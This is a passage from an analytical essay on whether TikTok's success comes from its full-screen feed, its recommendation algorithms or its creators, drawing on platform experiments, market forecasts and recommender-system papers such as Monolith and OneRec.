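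Whether the algorithm and the interface appear to interact also depends on the unit of measurement. If the bottom-right figure were 39, the interaction would be 3 minutes, but there would be no interaction in percentage terms because the algorithm would add exactly 30% on either feed.

This is also hard to test on real users. If Wei is right, the strong algorithm is strong partly because it trained on data from a full-screen feed. An experiment that moved people to a menu for a month but kept the trained algorithm would miss the feed's contribution to the algorithm. Most experiments also change only the algorithm or only the interface, so they compare just two of the four cases.

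### When a full-screen feed pays off

Zhang, Chen and colleagues analysed the four cases mathematically in *Slide or Feed*. In their economic model, a platform chooses between a full-screen feed ("slide") and a menu ("feed"). They place viewers and videos around a circle according to taste. A video is worth *v* to a viewer whose taste it matches perfectly, and less the further it is from the viewer on the circle.

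The recommender can't find the perfect match, but it can narrow the collection to a shortlist of videos close to the viewer's taste. A weaker algorithm produces a longer shortlist, which includes worse videos. The values of the videos on the shortlist are spread evenly between *L*, the value of the worst one, and *v*, the value of a perfect match. The full-screen feed plays one of them at random, so the average video watched is worth (*L* + *v*) / 2. The menu shows two and the viewer picks the better one, which raises the average to (*L* + 2*v*) / 3.

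The menu's advantage is the difference between those averages, (*v* − *L*) / 6. It shrinks as the algorithm improves, because *L* gets closer to *v*. The full-screen feed saves viewers the effort of choosing each video, and this advantage doesn't shrink. A platform therefore does better with a menu when its recommendations are poor and should switch to a full-screen feed once they are good enough. A larger supply of videos has the same effect as a better algorithm, because it puts more good matches near each viewer.

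The researchers illustrate this with a small collection of 14 videos and a menu that takes 2% more effort per video. Their formulas, with a modest rate of learning from viewers, then give these results:

| Length of shortlist | More viewing | More advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2.5 videos | Full-screen feed | Full-screen feed |
| About 2.5 to 4.6 videos | Full-screen feed | Menu feed |
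| Over about 4.6 videos | Menu feed | Menu feed |

The result in the middle row arises because people who choose their own videos get better ones and will put up with more advertisements. A company that looked only at viewing time would pick the less profitable design.

The same formulas give viewing for the four combinations of feed and algorithm, assuming a shortlist of 6 videos for the weak algorithm and 2 for the strong one. On the menu feed, the stronger algorithm raises viewing from 1.00 to 1.10 in the model's units. On the full-screen feed, it raises viewing from 0.98 to 1.14. The gain is 0.06 larger on the full-screen feed, so the interaction is positive. With the weak algorithm, switching from the menu feed to the full-screen feed slightly reduces viewing.

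This model is a good argument against the claim that the algorithm's quality doesn't matter, because in it a full-screen feed with bad recommendations would do worse than a menu. Narayanan could still be right that TikTok's algorithm is ordinary, since an ordinary algorithm may be good enough for a full-screen feed to do better than a menu.

How good the recommendations must be for the full-screen feed to produce more viewing than the menu depends heavily on how much effort choosing takes, which the researchers assume rather than measure. If the menu took 20% more effort per video instead of 2%, the full-screen feed would produce more viewing until the shortlist covered about 96% of the collection, so almost any algorithm would be good enough. Better recommendations would still add more viewing on the full-screen feed than on the menu, so the interface and the algorithm would still strengthen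 each other.

The model also favours the menu by leaving out the two advantages of full-screen feeds that Narayanan and Wei emphasise. In the model, viewers can't swipe away a bad video after two seconds, and the platform learns as much from a video chosen from a menu as from one watched on a full-screen feed.

In a two-period version of the model, a new platform sometimes earns the most by starting with a menu of videos and switching to a single-video feed once it has more data and more videos. Zhang and colleagues point to Kuaishou, which began with a two-column display and later added a tab for swiping through single videos. That fits the model, but Kuaishou could also have been copying a successful rival.

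### The sleep reminders that kept people up

Luo and colleagues studied an experiment that gives striking evidence that small changes in recommendations can matter on a full-screen feed. A Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short videos gently telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep.

From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform gave these videos a small boost in the rankings for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one reminder. Everyone else got the normal rankings. The researchers compared 100,000 people from each group.

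People in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the comparison group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. For someone who uses the app for 1.8 hours a day, the platform's average, 2.18% is a little over two minutes. But only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the whole effect came from the people who saw a reminder because of the boost, one video lasting under 30 seconds nearly doubled their late-night use.

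The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference became too small to distinguish from noise, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. If the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong and its estimate stays too low. The campaign broke this cycle by putting a celebrity in the feed. When some people responded, the system updated its estimate of their tastes, and their feeds became more appealing for weeks.

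Several results fit this explanation. The boosted group's feeds changed for at least eight weeks, with more games, anime and sports and fewer videos about cars, books and farming. The types of video that gained the most were those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended. Time spent on livestreams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

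Because the platform assigned users at random, the evidence for the increase in use is strong. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers could not observe the recommender's updates directly and inferred them from changes in the feeds. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share for games rose by nearly 4% in both periods. If the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity videos would probably have gained more. Alternatively, people who stay up later may watch different things, so the extra late-night viewing could itself have shifted the mix towards games and anime.

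The theory also predicts larger changes for people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system's estimates of their tastes should be the least certain. The estimated changes lean that way, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people feel warmer towards the app.

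Both groups used the same full-screen interface, so a change to the feed's contents produced the difference, whatever the exact mechanism. This is more evidence that the design isn't all that matters. The platform didn't test a menu feed, so the result doesn't show that the same change would have had less effect there. A smaller effect seems plausible, though, because few people browsing at 2 a.m. would click on a thumbnail of an actor telling them to go to sleep, whereas the full-screen feed played the video automatically.

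The researchers measured time on the app but didn't ask whether people enjoyed the extra viewing, regretted it or had been trying to stop. One campaign on one platform also can't show how often such interventions backfire.

### How lasting is "Not interested"?

Recommenders learn readily from what people watch, so users might hope to teach them to stop showing a topic. Kaplan and colleagues tested how well this works with TikTok's "Not interested" button. Within the first 200 videos on the feed, cooking made up 44.5% of what automated accounts with an interest in cooking saw, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5%, from a baseline of 1.5%.

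In a preliminary test with cooking, the team compared three ways of responding to the topic over the next 200 videos:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history. The team then ran the experiment 15 times across cooking, fitness and sports betting, and in 10 of the runs the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did.

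Some accounts then went back to watching the topic, while others with the same history kept rejecting it. The topic counted as having returned if the accounts that resumed watching saw significantly more of it than those that didn't. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs where accounts had skipped the topic, and in 5 of the 15 where they had used "Not interested". The button therefore protected accounts better, but in a third of its runs, watching the topic again undid at least some of the button's effect.

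Two hundred videos is only half of what the average user of the Chinese platform gets in a day, so the test is weak evidence of what happens over months. The researchers also didn't include accounts that pressed the button and then neither watched nor rejected the topic, so it isn't clear whether the effect fades without new encouragement.

Full-screen feeds make it hard for viewers to avoid signaling interest in a video. Someone trying to give up betting videos has to click on one in a menu feed to start watching again, but in a full-screen feed the video starts by itself, and hesitating for a few seconds can lead the recommender to show another.

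## What creators and social trends contribute

Interfaces and algorithms depend on the videos people make, so another explanation of TikTok's hold on people starts with creators and with the friends and strangers who share their videos. This was part of Narayanan's argument in 2022. He wrote that rivals could easily change their algorithms to rely less on follower counts, as TikTok does, but that their established creators were an obstacle.

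TikTok may be unusually good at persuading viewers to post their own videos, but experiments on large platforms suggest only a weak link between getting more people to post and keeping others watching for longer, at least over a week or two.

### How viewers become creators

On an app built around following, someone with no followers has no audience. On TikTok, according to Narayanan, how widely a video is shown depends mostly on the video itself and little on how many followers its maker has. Every new video also seems to get a minimum number of views. If that first audience responds well, the app shows the video to a larger group, and then to a larger one still. Narayanan based this on what many users had noticed, and he didn't say how large the minimum was.

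Guaranteeing creators a minimum audience for each video takes up viewers' attention, so it is much easier on a feed of short videos that people swipe through quickly. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 248 million videos that people uploaded to Kuaishou during 15 days in the summer of 2024, or five or six new videos a day for every 100 daily users. If a platform with five uploads per 100 users guaranteed each video 300 views, an invented figure, each user would have to supply 15 views a day. Someone who gets 400 videos a day, the average on the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied, would hardly notice 15 of them. Someone who picks ten videos a day from a menu couldn't supply 15 views even if all ten were new uploads.

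Short videos are also easier to make. The median video lasts 18 seconds on Kuaishou and 59 seconds on Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos. Everyday life accounts for 44% of videos on Kuaishou and 31% on Bilibili. Gaming, which takes more equipment and skill to film well, accounts for 8% and 28%. This fits the idea that shorter videos attract creators who have only a phone, although the two sites also attract different audiences. Narayanan adds that TikTok's editing tools were better and more fun than its rivals', and that the app was far more successful at turning viewers into creators.

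Narayanan also thinks TikTok benefits from having few stars. The company paid creators nothing until 2020 and little after that. Viewers rarely become strongly attached to particular creators, so few creators have enough power to resist changes to the app's design or algorithm. He thought this arguably took advantage of creators, and he didn't recommend it to other companies.

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, describes an experiment that tested whether a bigger audience makes people post more. For two weeks in spring 2022, a large Asian short-video platform ranked the videos of about 480,000 randomly chosen small creators higher than usual. Small creators, defined as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, make up about 99% of the platform's creators. Viewers saw the chosen creators' videos nearly four times as often as the comparison group's.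 The chosen creators gained followers almost four times as fast, replied to comments more often and posted 5.87% more videos, with no drop in quality.

An audience encourages people to post, but a huge increase in exposure produced only a modest increase in output. Among small creators, the effect was stronger for those who already had more viewers. A platform couldn't do the same for everyone, because giving one creator more views leaves fewer for others. The experiment measured existing creators, so it doesn't show how many viewers would post for the first time if they expected an audience.

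### Sounds, trends and videos sent to friends

TikTok lets people reuse the sound from somebody else's video. Tapping the sound's name shows other videos that use it and a button for recording a new one. A joke or a dance can then spread as a template, because each person only has to add their own version. Trends may also bring viewers back in a way a single good video can't, because new versions keep appearing and some make sense only to people who saw the earlier ones. Comments have a similar effect when people return to see who replied.

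People also share videos through private messages. James Boasberg, the judge in the Meta antitrust case, wrote that people a decade ago posted updates for all their friends to see, while users now are more likely to scroll through recommended videos and "then share by sending that content as a private message" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). A message like that can lead someone who had closed the app to reopen it, whereas swiping can only lengthen a session that has already started.

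*Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026), found that American teens largely turn to all three apps for fun and connection. TikTok has also invested in features for friends, which suggests it did not think a good feed was enough. According to the ruling quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*, TikTok lets users follow people they know and has tried to make those offline connections a bigger part of the app.

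On Kuaishou, people share 0.67% of the 10-second videos they see (two or three in every 400), about twice the rate on Bilibili. Chen and colleagues were surprised, because a full-screen feed counts a view even when the person has no interest in the video, which should lower the rate. (They write in their abstract that Kuaishou's users like and share less per view, but their measurements show the opposite for videos of typical length.) They suggest that good recommendations help explain the high rate, which would make sharing partly a product of the algorithm.

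This evidence is all descriptive. To measure how much trends and messages add to viewing, a platform would have to switch off shared sounds or private sharing for a random group of users. The published experiments on video supply instead changed whose videos people saw.

### Removing small creators and removing stars

Hu and colleagues found no sign that removing some small creators' videos reduces viewing. Their experiment on the same Asian platform ran for 11 days in December 2022 and covered 13.6 million viewers. For a third of them, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos before the recommender made its choices. Those viewers watched 0.33% more than the rest, which is about 19 extra seconds a day for someone who watches for 95 minutes.

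The likely reason is that small creators' videos are less appealing on average. People watched at least 90% of the video in 16% of views of small creators' work, compared with 36% of views of other creators' work. When the small creators' videos disappeared, the system replaced them with videos that more people finish.

The researchers also looked at the most active viewers, the few per cent who account for 42% of all watch time. They concluded that removing small creators' videos reduced this group's viewing, because heavy viewers value variety. The evidence for this is thin, though the finding would matter for a study of people who can't stop watching. Their published estimates imply a fall of only about 0.1%, with enough uncertainty that the true change could be zero. The heavy viewers also watched just 0.06 fewer categories of video, out of more than 30. The safer conclusion is that the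 heaviest viewers didn't share in the others' small gain.

The experiment was a mild test of how much the long tail matters. If a platform removes half of a niche's 200 good videos, 100 remain, and a fan may never notice. The small creators also kept their audience among the other two-thirds of viewers, so they had no reason to stop posting. A platform that stopped showing their videos to anyone would lose some of these creators, including a few who would have become stars the next year.

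Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, using a video app they call Platform V, which has a full-screen feed and over 380 million daily users. They randomly picked 15% of the most popular 0.3% of creators, or less than 0.05% of all creators. For eight days in January 2021, the recommender left those creators' videos out of the feeds of a tenth of users. Another tenth served as the comparison group.

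The researchers then analysed 100,000 people from the two groups who had both watched and posted videos in the previous month. Those who no longer saw the missing stars spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their new videos got about as many likes, comments and shares as the comparison group's.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra uploads. People who watch less have more time to film, or people who see ordinary creators in their feeds may think they have a decent chance of success. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about people who only watch, since everyone in the sample had recently posted. People like those in the sample supply about 90% of the platform's videos but account for only 30% of viewing.

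The two removals are only loosely comparable, because they involved different kinds of users and took place almost two years apart. Still, removing a tiny number of stars changed viewing about four times as much as removing half of the small creators' videos, and in the opposite direction. Popular creators therefore seem to do more than small ones to keep people watching from day to day. Small creators matter more for the supply of new videos. Zeng and colleagues modeled how users divide their time between watching and posting, and their results suggest that a platform that values new uploads as well as minutes watched should often show people creators who are less popular than the ones it shows now.

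Neither experiment lasted long enough to test whether small creators matter over several years. If feeds full of stars discourage people from posting, the loss might appear only later, when there are fewer new videos and stars.

### Who gets the views on Kuaishou

Platform-wide data also suggest that viewers mostly watch hits. Chen and colleagues compared the views that videos on Kuaishou and Bilibili received in their first seven days.

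| Share of videos or views | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Views going to the top 0.1% of videos | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Views going to the bottom 80% of videos | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Videos with ten views or fewer | 36.1% | 15.9% |

The last row is evidence that full-screen feeds don't guarantee everyone an audience. The researchers left out videos that nobody watched, yet more than a third of the rest reached ten viewers or fewer. TikTok may guarantee a larger minimum audience than Kuaishou does, but a feed can work well without a large one.

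Ordinary creators nevertheless had a better chance on Kuaishou than on Bilibili of making a hit, which the researchers defined as a video among the 5% most viewed on its platform. On Bilibili, the large audiences consistently went to popular creators. On Kuaishou, views varied much more between one person's videos, so someone who usually did badly, or had no following, could occasionally make one of the few videos that drew enormous audiences.

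This fits Narayanan's description of an app that evaluates the video rather than the creator, and it helps explain why people keep posting when most of their videos fail. But a "hit" may be a modest success on a platform where so many videos get almost no views. The two sites differ in video length and subject as well as layout, so the comparison can't show that the full-screen feed caused the difference.

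Even when viewing is concentrated on the most popular videos, people can see different ones. The top 0.1% of Kuaishou's videos from those two weeks is about 248,000 videos, far more than anyone could watch, so the recommender still has to choose among them.

### Reels, Shorts and Kuaishou as a test

Several companies have copied the full-screen feed, which provides a rough test of what a company needs besides the layout. Kuaishou began with a menu, but by 2024 its app opened directly on a feed of recommended videos, Chen and colleagues report. Their figures come from after the change, so they can't show how much more people watched because of it. Instagram and YouTube provide better evidence because analysts have tracked their use for years.

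Narayanan blamed creators for much of the weakness he saw in Reels and Shorts in 2022. According to an internal report he cites, most Reels users had no engagement at all. Instagram's stars had spent years building up followers and would rebel if the app began to ignore them. Most people making Shorts were established YouTubers who hoped to send viewers to their main channels, where they could earn money. He called this a case of the innovator's dilemma, Clayton Christensen's term for how success can hold back established companies.

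#### What the companies report

Meta's own figures show fast growth since then. Meta (2025) told investors that people were spending over 30% more time on Instagram videos than a year earlier, and that Reels was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said that Instagram had reached 2 billion daily users and that total time on the app had grown by more than 10% in a year. Time per user reached a record in the third quarter, according to *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta attributes most of this growth to better recommendations.

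YouTube reports views rather than time. The Miami Herald's *Google's CEO just dropped a wild new YouTube number* gives the latest company totals as 200 billion Shorts views a day and, by March 2026, 10 million channels publishing Shorts daily. AdExchanger's *Based on its Q3 earnings maybe AIphabet should just change its name* quotes a Google executive who put daily views at over 70 billion on an earlier call. Some of that increase probably comes from a change in definition. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view whenever a Short starts to play, however briefly. The number of channels is more informative about creators, because that many people would not be publishing every day if Shorts were still mainly a sideline for established YouTubers.

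The figures companies choose to publish don't allow a direct comparison with TikTok. Meta gives growth rates but not minutes, and view counts are a poor measure of how long people watched.

#### What outsiders estimate

Most of the independent figures are US forecasts by the market research firm EMARKETER. In 2019 Meta's apps accounted for 51.8% of the time Americans spent on social video, according to Advanced Television's *Meta driving growth in social video time spent*. By 2022 their share had fallen to 37.4%. It then began to recover, and EMARKETER expected it to reach 40.8% in 2024.

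The firm's estimates for whole apps, given in EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case*, average the time across all American adults, including those who never open the app:

| Minutes a day per US adult | 2023 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 19 | 18 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 38 | 38 |
| YouTube | 35 | 44 |

By this measure, TikTok has stopped growing, while its rivals have held steady or grown. But the figures include ordinary YouTube videos and Facebook posts, so they don't measure Reels or Shorts alone.

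TikTok keeps a clear lead in time per user. EMARKETER's *TikTok Marketing 2026* (2026) forecast that TikTok's American users would spend 57 minutes a day on the app that year. In the same firm's *Social Users and Time Spent Forecast 2026*, Smiley expected adult Instagram users to spend 25 minutes a day watching video there. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), two-thirds of TikTok's American users said they spent more than an hour a day on it, while half of Instagram's said they spent less than an hour.

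These averages exaggerate TikTok's advantage as a feed. Many people open Instagram for messages or photos and watch few videos, which lowers its average, while almost everyone who opens TikTok is there to watch videos. EMARKETER also revises its forecasts, and a year earlier it had put TikTok's figure for 2025 at 52 minutes and falling.

People in South Korea spent 567 million hours on Instagram in August 2026, according to measurements by the analytics firm IGAWorks reported in 변상근 (2026), *인스타그램, 총 사용시간서 카카오톡 첫 추월…두 달 연속 우위*. That was more than they spent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, and second only to YouTube's 2.3 billion hours. TikTok was not among the top five apps. These totals depend on both how many people use an app and how long each person spends on it.

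#### Has the gap closed?

Reels and Shorts have caught up with TikTok in audience size, and probably passed it, but the typical TikTok user still spends longer watching. Instagram had a full-screen feed from 2020, but Meta kept losing ground to TikTok for two more years. This suggests that the layout is not enough on its own, and that Meta's later recovery depended on something that took longer to build.

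The supply of creators is one possible explanation, and the growth in channels publishing Shorts supports it. But the strong version of Narayanan's argument, that established creators would block the change, has not held up. Instagram now shows people mostly strangers' videos, which is close to what he expected its stars to resist. Their resistance may have slowed the company, but didn't stop it. EMARKETER's *Meta Q3 earnings surge as Instagram drives ad growth* reported that Reels accounts for half of all time on Instagram, and that in India, which bans TikTok, the app opens straight into Reels.

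People also seem fairly willing to swap one feed for another. Boasberg examined what users did when TikTok briefly went offline in the United States. Lima-Strong reports that the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube. When Meta's apps failed, people turned first to TikTok and YouTube. If TikTok's creators and trends were its main attraction, its users should have been harder to satisfy elsewhere. A short outage is a limited test, however, because someone who misses a favourite creator for a day may just wait.

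Better ranking is the other possible explanation, and ranking improved over the same years as supply. Money contributed to both. The ruling that Pixel Envy quotes put Meta's spending on Reels at about $4 billion in one year and $4.5 billion in the next. A single statistic can also reflect both creators and the algorithm. In the third quarter of 2026, almost 45% of the Reels that Instagram recommended were less than a day old, 11 percentage points more than in the previous quarter, according to Hutchinson. Creators had to upload those videos, and the ranking models had to score them within hours, before many people had watched them.

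Meta now plans to depend less on creators. On the July 2026 call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described videos and images generated by the company's AI models as a third source for its feeds, alongside friends and creators, and called it "nearly infinite". If viewers watch AI-generated videos as readily as they now watch strangers' clips, a large community of creators will matter less to a feed's success than it did in 2022.

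## The case that better algorithms hold people longer

Platforms spend heavily on improving the software that chooses which videos to show. Kuaishou trained OneRec, a recommender it launched in 2025, on 90 servers with eight top-end graphics processors each, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The reasoning is that if a model predicts more accurately what someone will watch, the next video is more likely to be worth staying for, so the person stops later.

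ByteDance also behaved as if its algorithm were valuable when the United States tried to force a sale of TikTok. The Daily Star's *How does TikTok's algorithm work?*, citing Reuters, reported that the company would rather shut the app down there than sell it, because the algorithms were core to its business. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sale would also have given a buyer the software behind ByteDance's main Chinese product, Douyin. TikTok's algorithm came largely from Douyin, and a source told Reuters that the two remained similar. In 2020, China had also given itself the power to block exports of such algorithms.

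Some outside experts agree that the algorithm is what matters. "The secret sauce with TikTok is the algorithm," John Wihbey, who studies media at Northeastern University, said in the university's *Will another social media platform be able to replicate TikTok's 'special sauce'?* He thought Shorts and Reels offered the same format without the algorithm that made it work.

Yikai Li, a former ByteDance director quoted by The Daily Star, said that around 2018 and 2019 Douyin's staff tagged every clip by hand, then tagged users according to the clips they had watched. He said the company later did the same for TikTok. This answers Narayanan even if the method is standard, because better labels can improve its predictions. Companies use A/B tests to find out whether better predictions keep people watching, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the system.

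### Monolith and learning within minutes

A recommender that learns only from old data will miss a change in a user's mood. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that shortens the delay between a user's action and the model learning from it. The system logs actions such as likes and pairs each one with the information the model had when it made the recommendation. One copy of the model trains on these pairs as they arrive, and every few minutes the system sends the changes to the copy that serves users.

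The models take up several terabytes, so ByteDance can't replace a whole one every minute. But most of that space holds the positions of users and videos on the map of tastes, and only a small fraction of them change at a time. Liu and colleagues calculate that updating 100,000 positions means sending about 400 megabytes. The network that turns positions into predictions changes much more slowly, and ByteDance updates it once a day.

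Monolith also gives each user and each video a separate position. Some other systems save memory by making some users or videos share one, so they might treat a gardener and a boxing fan as the same person. In a test on a public set of film ratings, the engineers made about 8% of users share positions, and the predictions got worse.

Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that the model scores an advertisement that a user clicked higher than one that a user ignored. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect model gets 100%. On a public record of advertising clicks, a model updated every 30 minutes scored 79.80%, against 79.43% for one with no updates. Updating every five hours reached 79.66%, about 62% of the improvement.

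ByteDance then ran a live A/B test on one of its advertising models. Over seven days, continuous updating improved AUC by 14% to 18%. That is at least 30 times the gain on the public data, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. AUC here measures how well the model predicted responses to advertisements, not how long people watched videos.

Monolith therefore supports the argument only by inference. Jason Fung, who used to run TikTok's gaming unit, told Reuters that short videos let the company learn about a user every couple of seconds, while YouTube might wait ten minutes. Fast updating is more useful when data arrives that quickly. If Fung is right, this is another case of coupling, because a rival using the same software with long videos would have less data for it to learn from.

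### OneRec and the end of the chain

In the usual chain of models, later models can't recover a good video that the first, rough one discarded. Kuaishou's engineers also found that more than half of their chain's computing resources went to storing and moving data.

OneRec does the whole job with one model, which predicts the next video much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Because Kuaishou has billions of videos, the engineers gave each one a short code of three numbers, running from broad to narrow groups. The first number might stand for cooking, the second for baking and the third for bread. Software forms the groups based on the videos' images, words and sounds, and on which videos appeal to the same people, and the groups needn't match any category a person would recognise.

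To make a recommendation, the model takes in the user's age and other basic facts, the last 20 videos they watched, 256 videos they responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 more. It then generates the codes of 512 candidate videos. Each code consists of three numbers with 8,192 options each, which allows about 550 billion codes. That is far more than there are videos, so the model sometimes generates a code that matches no video. At one point in training, more than half of the codes it generated matched no video.

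The engineers first trained OneRec to predict what users had watched in the past. But the old system had selected those videos, so a model that only imitated the record could never do much better than that system. The engineers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which OneRec proposes videos, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring proposals more likely. The reward model predicts likes, viewing and other responses and learns how to combine them for each user. It replaces a weighted sum like the one in TikTok's leaked formula, though engineers still set how much each response counts in its training.

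Kuaishou's first A/B test covered 1% of the traffic on its main page. Total watch time rose by 1.68%, and the average time spent on each video shown rose by 6.56%, according to *OneRec* (2025). A tenfold smaller version of the model raised total watch time by 0.57%. A later test used 5% of traffic for a week and reported time in the app, which is a different measure. These are the results for the main Kuaishou app, compared with the existing chain:

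| Change in | OneRec alone | OneRec, with the reward model picking from its candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time watching videos | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |

OneRec alone only matched the old system. It did better once the engineers added a final selection step, which is a kind of ranking. On Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version of the app, the full system raised time spent in the app by 1.24%.

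Watch time rose more than time in the app, perhaps because people spent less of each visit on things other than videos. The same test could therefore be reported as a gain of 0.5% or 2%, depending on the measure. *KuaiRand* (2022) put Kuaishou's average use at 128 minutes a day, and 0.54% of that is about 40 seconds, enough for two typical videos.

OneRec also cost about a tenth as much to run as the old chain, so Kuaishou would have had a good reason to adopt it even if it had not increased watch time.

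Some of the tuning experiments show why more watch time isn't always better. When the engineers rewarded OneRec only for predicted viewing, viewing time rose by about 5% and time in the app by 1.5%, but people watched 15% fewer videos. That looks like the familiar bias towards long videos. The engineers wrote that such gains don't necessarily indicate good recommendations, and chose the broader reward. They also found that OneRec, left unfiltered, showed many more clips from content farms, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. Lowering the reward for those clips cut their share of views by 9.59% with no noticeable loss of time in the app.

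Later versions further increased time spent, but some other measures got worse. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports more gains on both apps, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. If creators need an audience to keep posting, a short test would measure the extra viewing but miss much of the harm from that drop. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version for Kuaishou's Brazilian app, Kwai, with separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos. In a seven-day test against the simpler OneRec, it raised time per device by 0.37% and helped new videos too.

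### MixFormer and larger models

ByteDance has mostly kept the chain and improved the ranking model within it. This model has to search a long viewing history for clues and also combine hundreds of facts about the user, the video and the moment. ByteDance's earlier system first summarized the history, then passed the summary to a second part that combined the facts. The two parts had to share the same limited computing power, and the history search benefited little from what the second part worked out.

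*MixFormer* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does both together. It turns the facts about the user and a candidate video into 16 queries and uses each one to search the user's history. If the candidate is a noodle recipe at midnight, one query might find earlier cooking videos and another might find what the user tends to watch late at night. The real queries are strings of numbers and rarely have such clear meanings. The model uses the results to improve the next set of queries, and repeats the process four times before predicting, for example, whether the user will finish or skip the video.

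Doing this separately for hundreds of candidates would be slow, so the engineers designed the model to do the calculations that depend only on the user once and reuse the results for every candidate. This cut the computation by 36% with almost no loss of accuracy and let ByteDance run a model with over a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

In a two-week A/B test, MixFormer raised time in the app by 0.28% on Douyin and 0.41% on Douyin Lite. Comments rose by 0.7% and 1.9%, respectively. The number of days on which people opened the app rose by only about 0.04% on Douyin, so nearly all the extra time came from longer use on days when people would have opened the app anyway. The most active Douyin users increased their time by 0.29% and the least active by 0.25%, so the most active users probably added the most minutes.

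### What a gain of 1% can show

These results are good evidence that better models increase viewing. The companies assigned versions at random and tested them on very large numbers of users, so even a tiny difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent in the app as statistically significant.

The tests are much less informative about how important the algorithm is overall, because each compared a new model with one that was already very good. Suppose a strong algorithm keeps people on a full-screen feed for 50 minutes a day, as in the earlier invented example. A 1% improvement would raise that to 50.5 minutes, and the test result would be the same whether a weak algorithm kept people for 49 minutes or for 5. The test also leaves out the menu feed, since both groups swipe through the same screen. An experiment that removes personalisation is needed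 to find out what a basic algorithm achieves.

Huang and colleagues' tests on past data suggest that recent gains in accuracy are small. Given one video that a viewer finished and one that a viewer didn't, the simplest model, with 9 million parameters, ranked the finished one higher about 86% of the time. MixFormer, with 136 times as many parameters, did so about 87% of the time. But even the simplest model was personalised and used the viewer's history, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a crude recommender would be. A small increase in accuracy can also change which of many good candidates comes first.

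Other changes to the feed, such as the celebrity sleep reminders and the removal of a few stars' videos, have had similar or larger effects, so a better model is not always the most powerful way to improve what people see.

#### Do small gains compound?

Supporters of the algorithmic explanation can reasonably reply that companies make these improvements again and again. ByteDance's *RankMixer* (2025) raised time spent in the Douyin app by 1% after full deployment. MixFormer then gained another 0.28% over a system that included RankMixer, so together the two would add 1.28%. Kuaishou engineers also reported an increase in time spent after testing *PIT* (2026) against OneRec-V2 for 24 days.

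If a company found ten improvements of 0.3% a year and they all lasted, use would rise by 3% in one year and 16% in five. After five years, someone who now watches for an hour a day would watch for almost 70 minutes. MixFormer's gains were still growing when the two-week test ended, so the published figure may be too low.

The combined effect is probably smaller than this sum. Companies publish the changes that worked. Two improvements may correct the same mistake, and the benefit of a new model may fade as people get used to it. An A/B test also measures what happens when one app improves and its rivals stay the same. If Instagram improves as quickly as TikTok, each company can run a long series of successful tests while the time people spend on its app hardly changes.

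EMARKETER's forecasts look more like that. They have TikTok's time per American adult slipping slightly between 2023 and 2027, whereas growth of 3% a year would have added about 13%. The forecasts cover only one country, and TikTok might have lost much more viewing time without the improvements. Still, the sum of a company's test results is not a reliable measure of how much people's viewing has grown.

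### Meta's larger numbers

In October 2025 Meta told investors that its recommendation systems had led to 5% more time on Facebook in the third quarter and 10% more on Threads, its text-based rival to Twitter. Those gains are several times what ByteDance and Kuaishou found for a single new model, probably because they combine the effects of many changes.

Threads is mainly a scrolling feed of short posts, so if the company is right about the Threads figure, better ranking can add a lot of time without a full-screen video feed. But Threads only launched in 2023, and a young app has more room to improve than one that engineers have been tuning for a decade.

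Meta didn't describe the comparison behind either number, and it has an interest in telling investors that its heavy spending on computing is working. The claims are plausible but much weaker evidence than the A/B tests.

### Is the recommender still standard?

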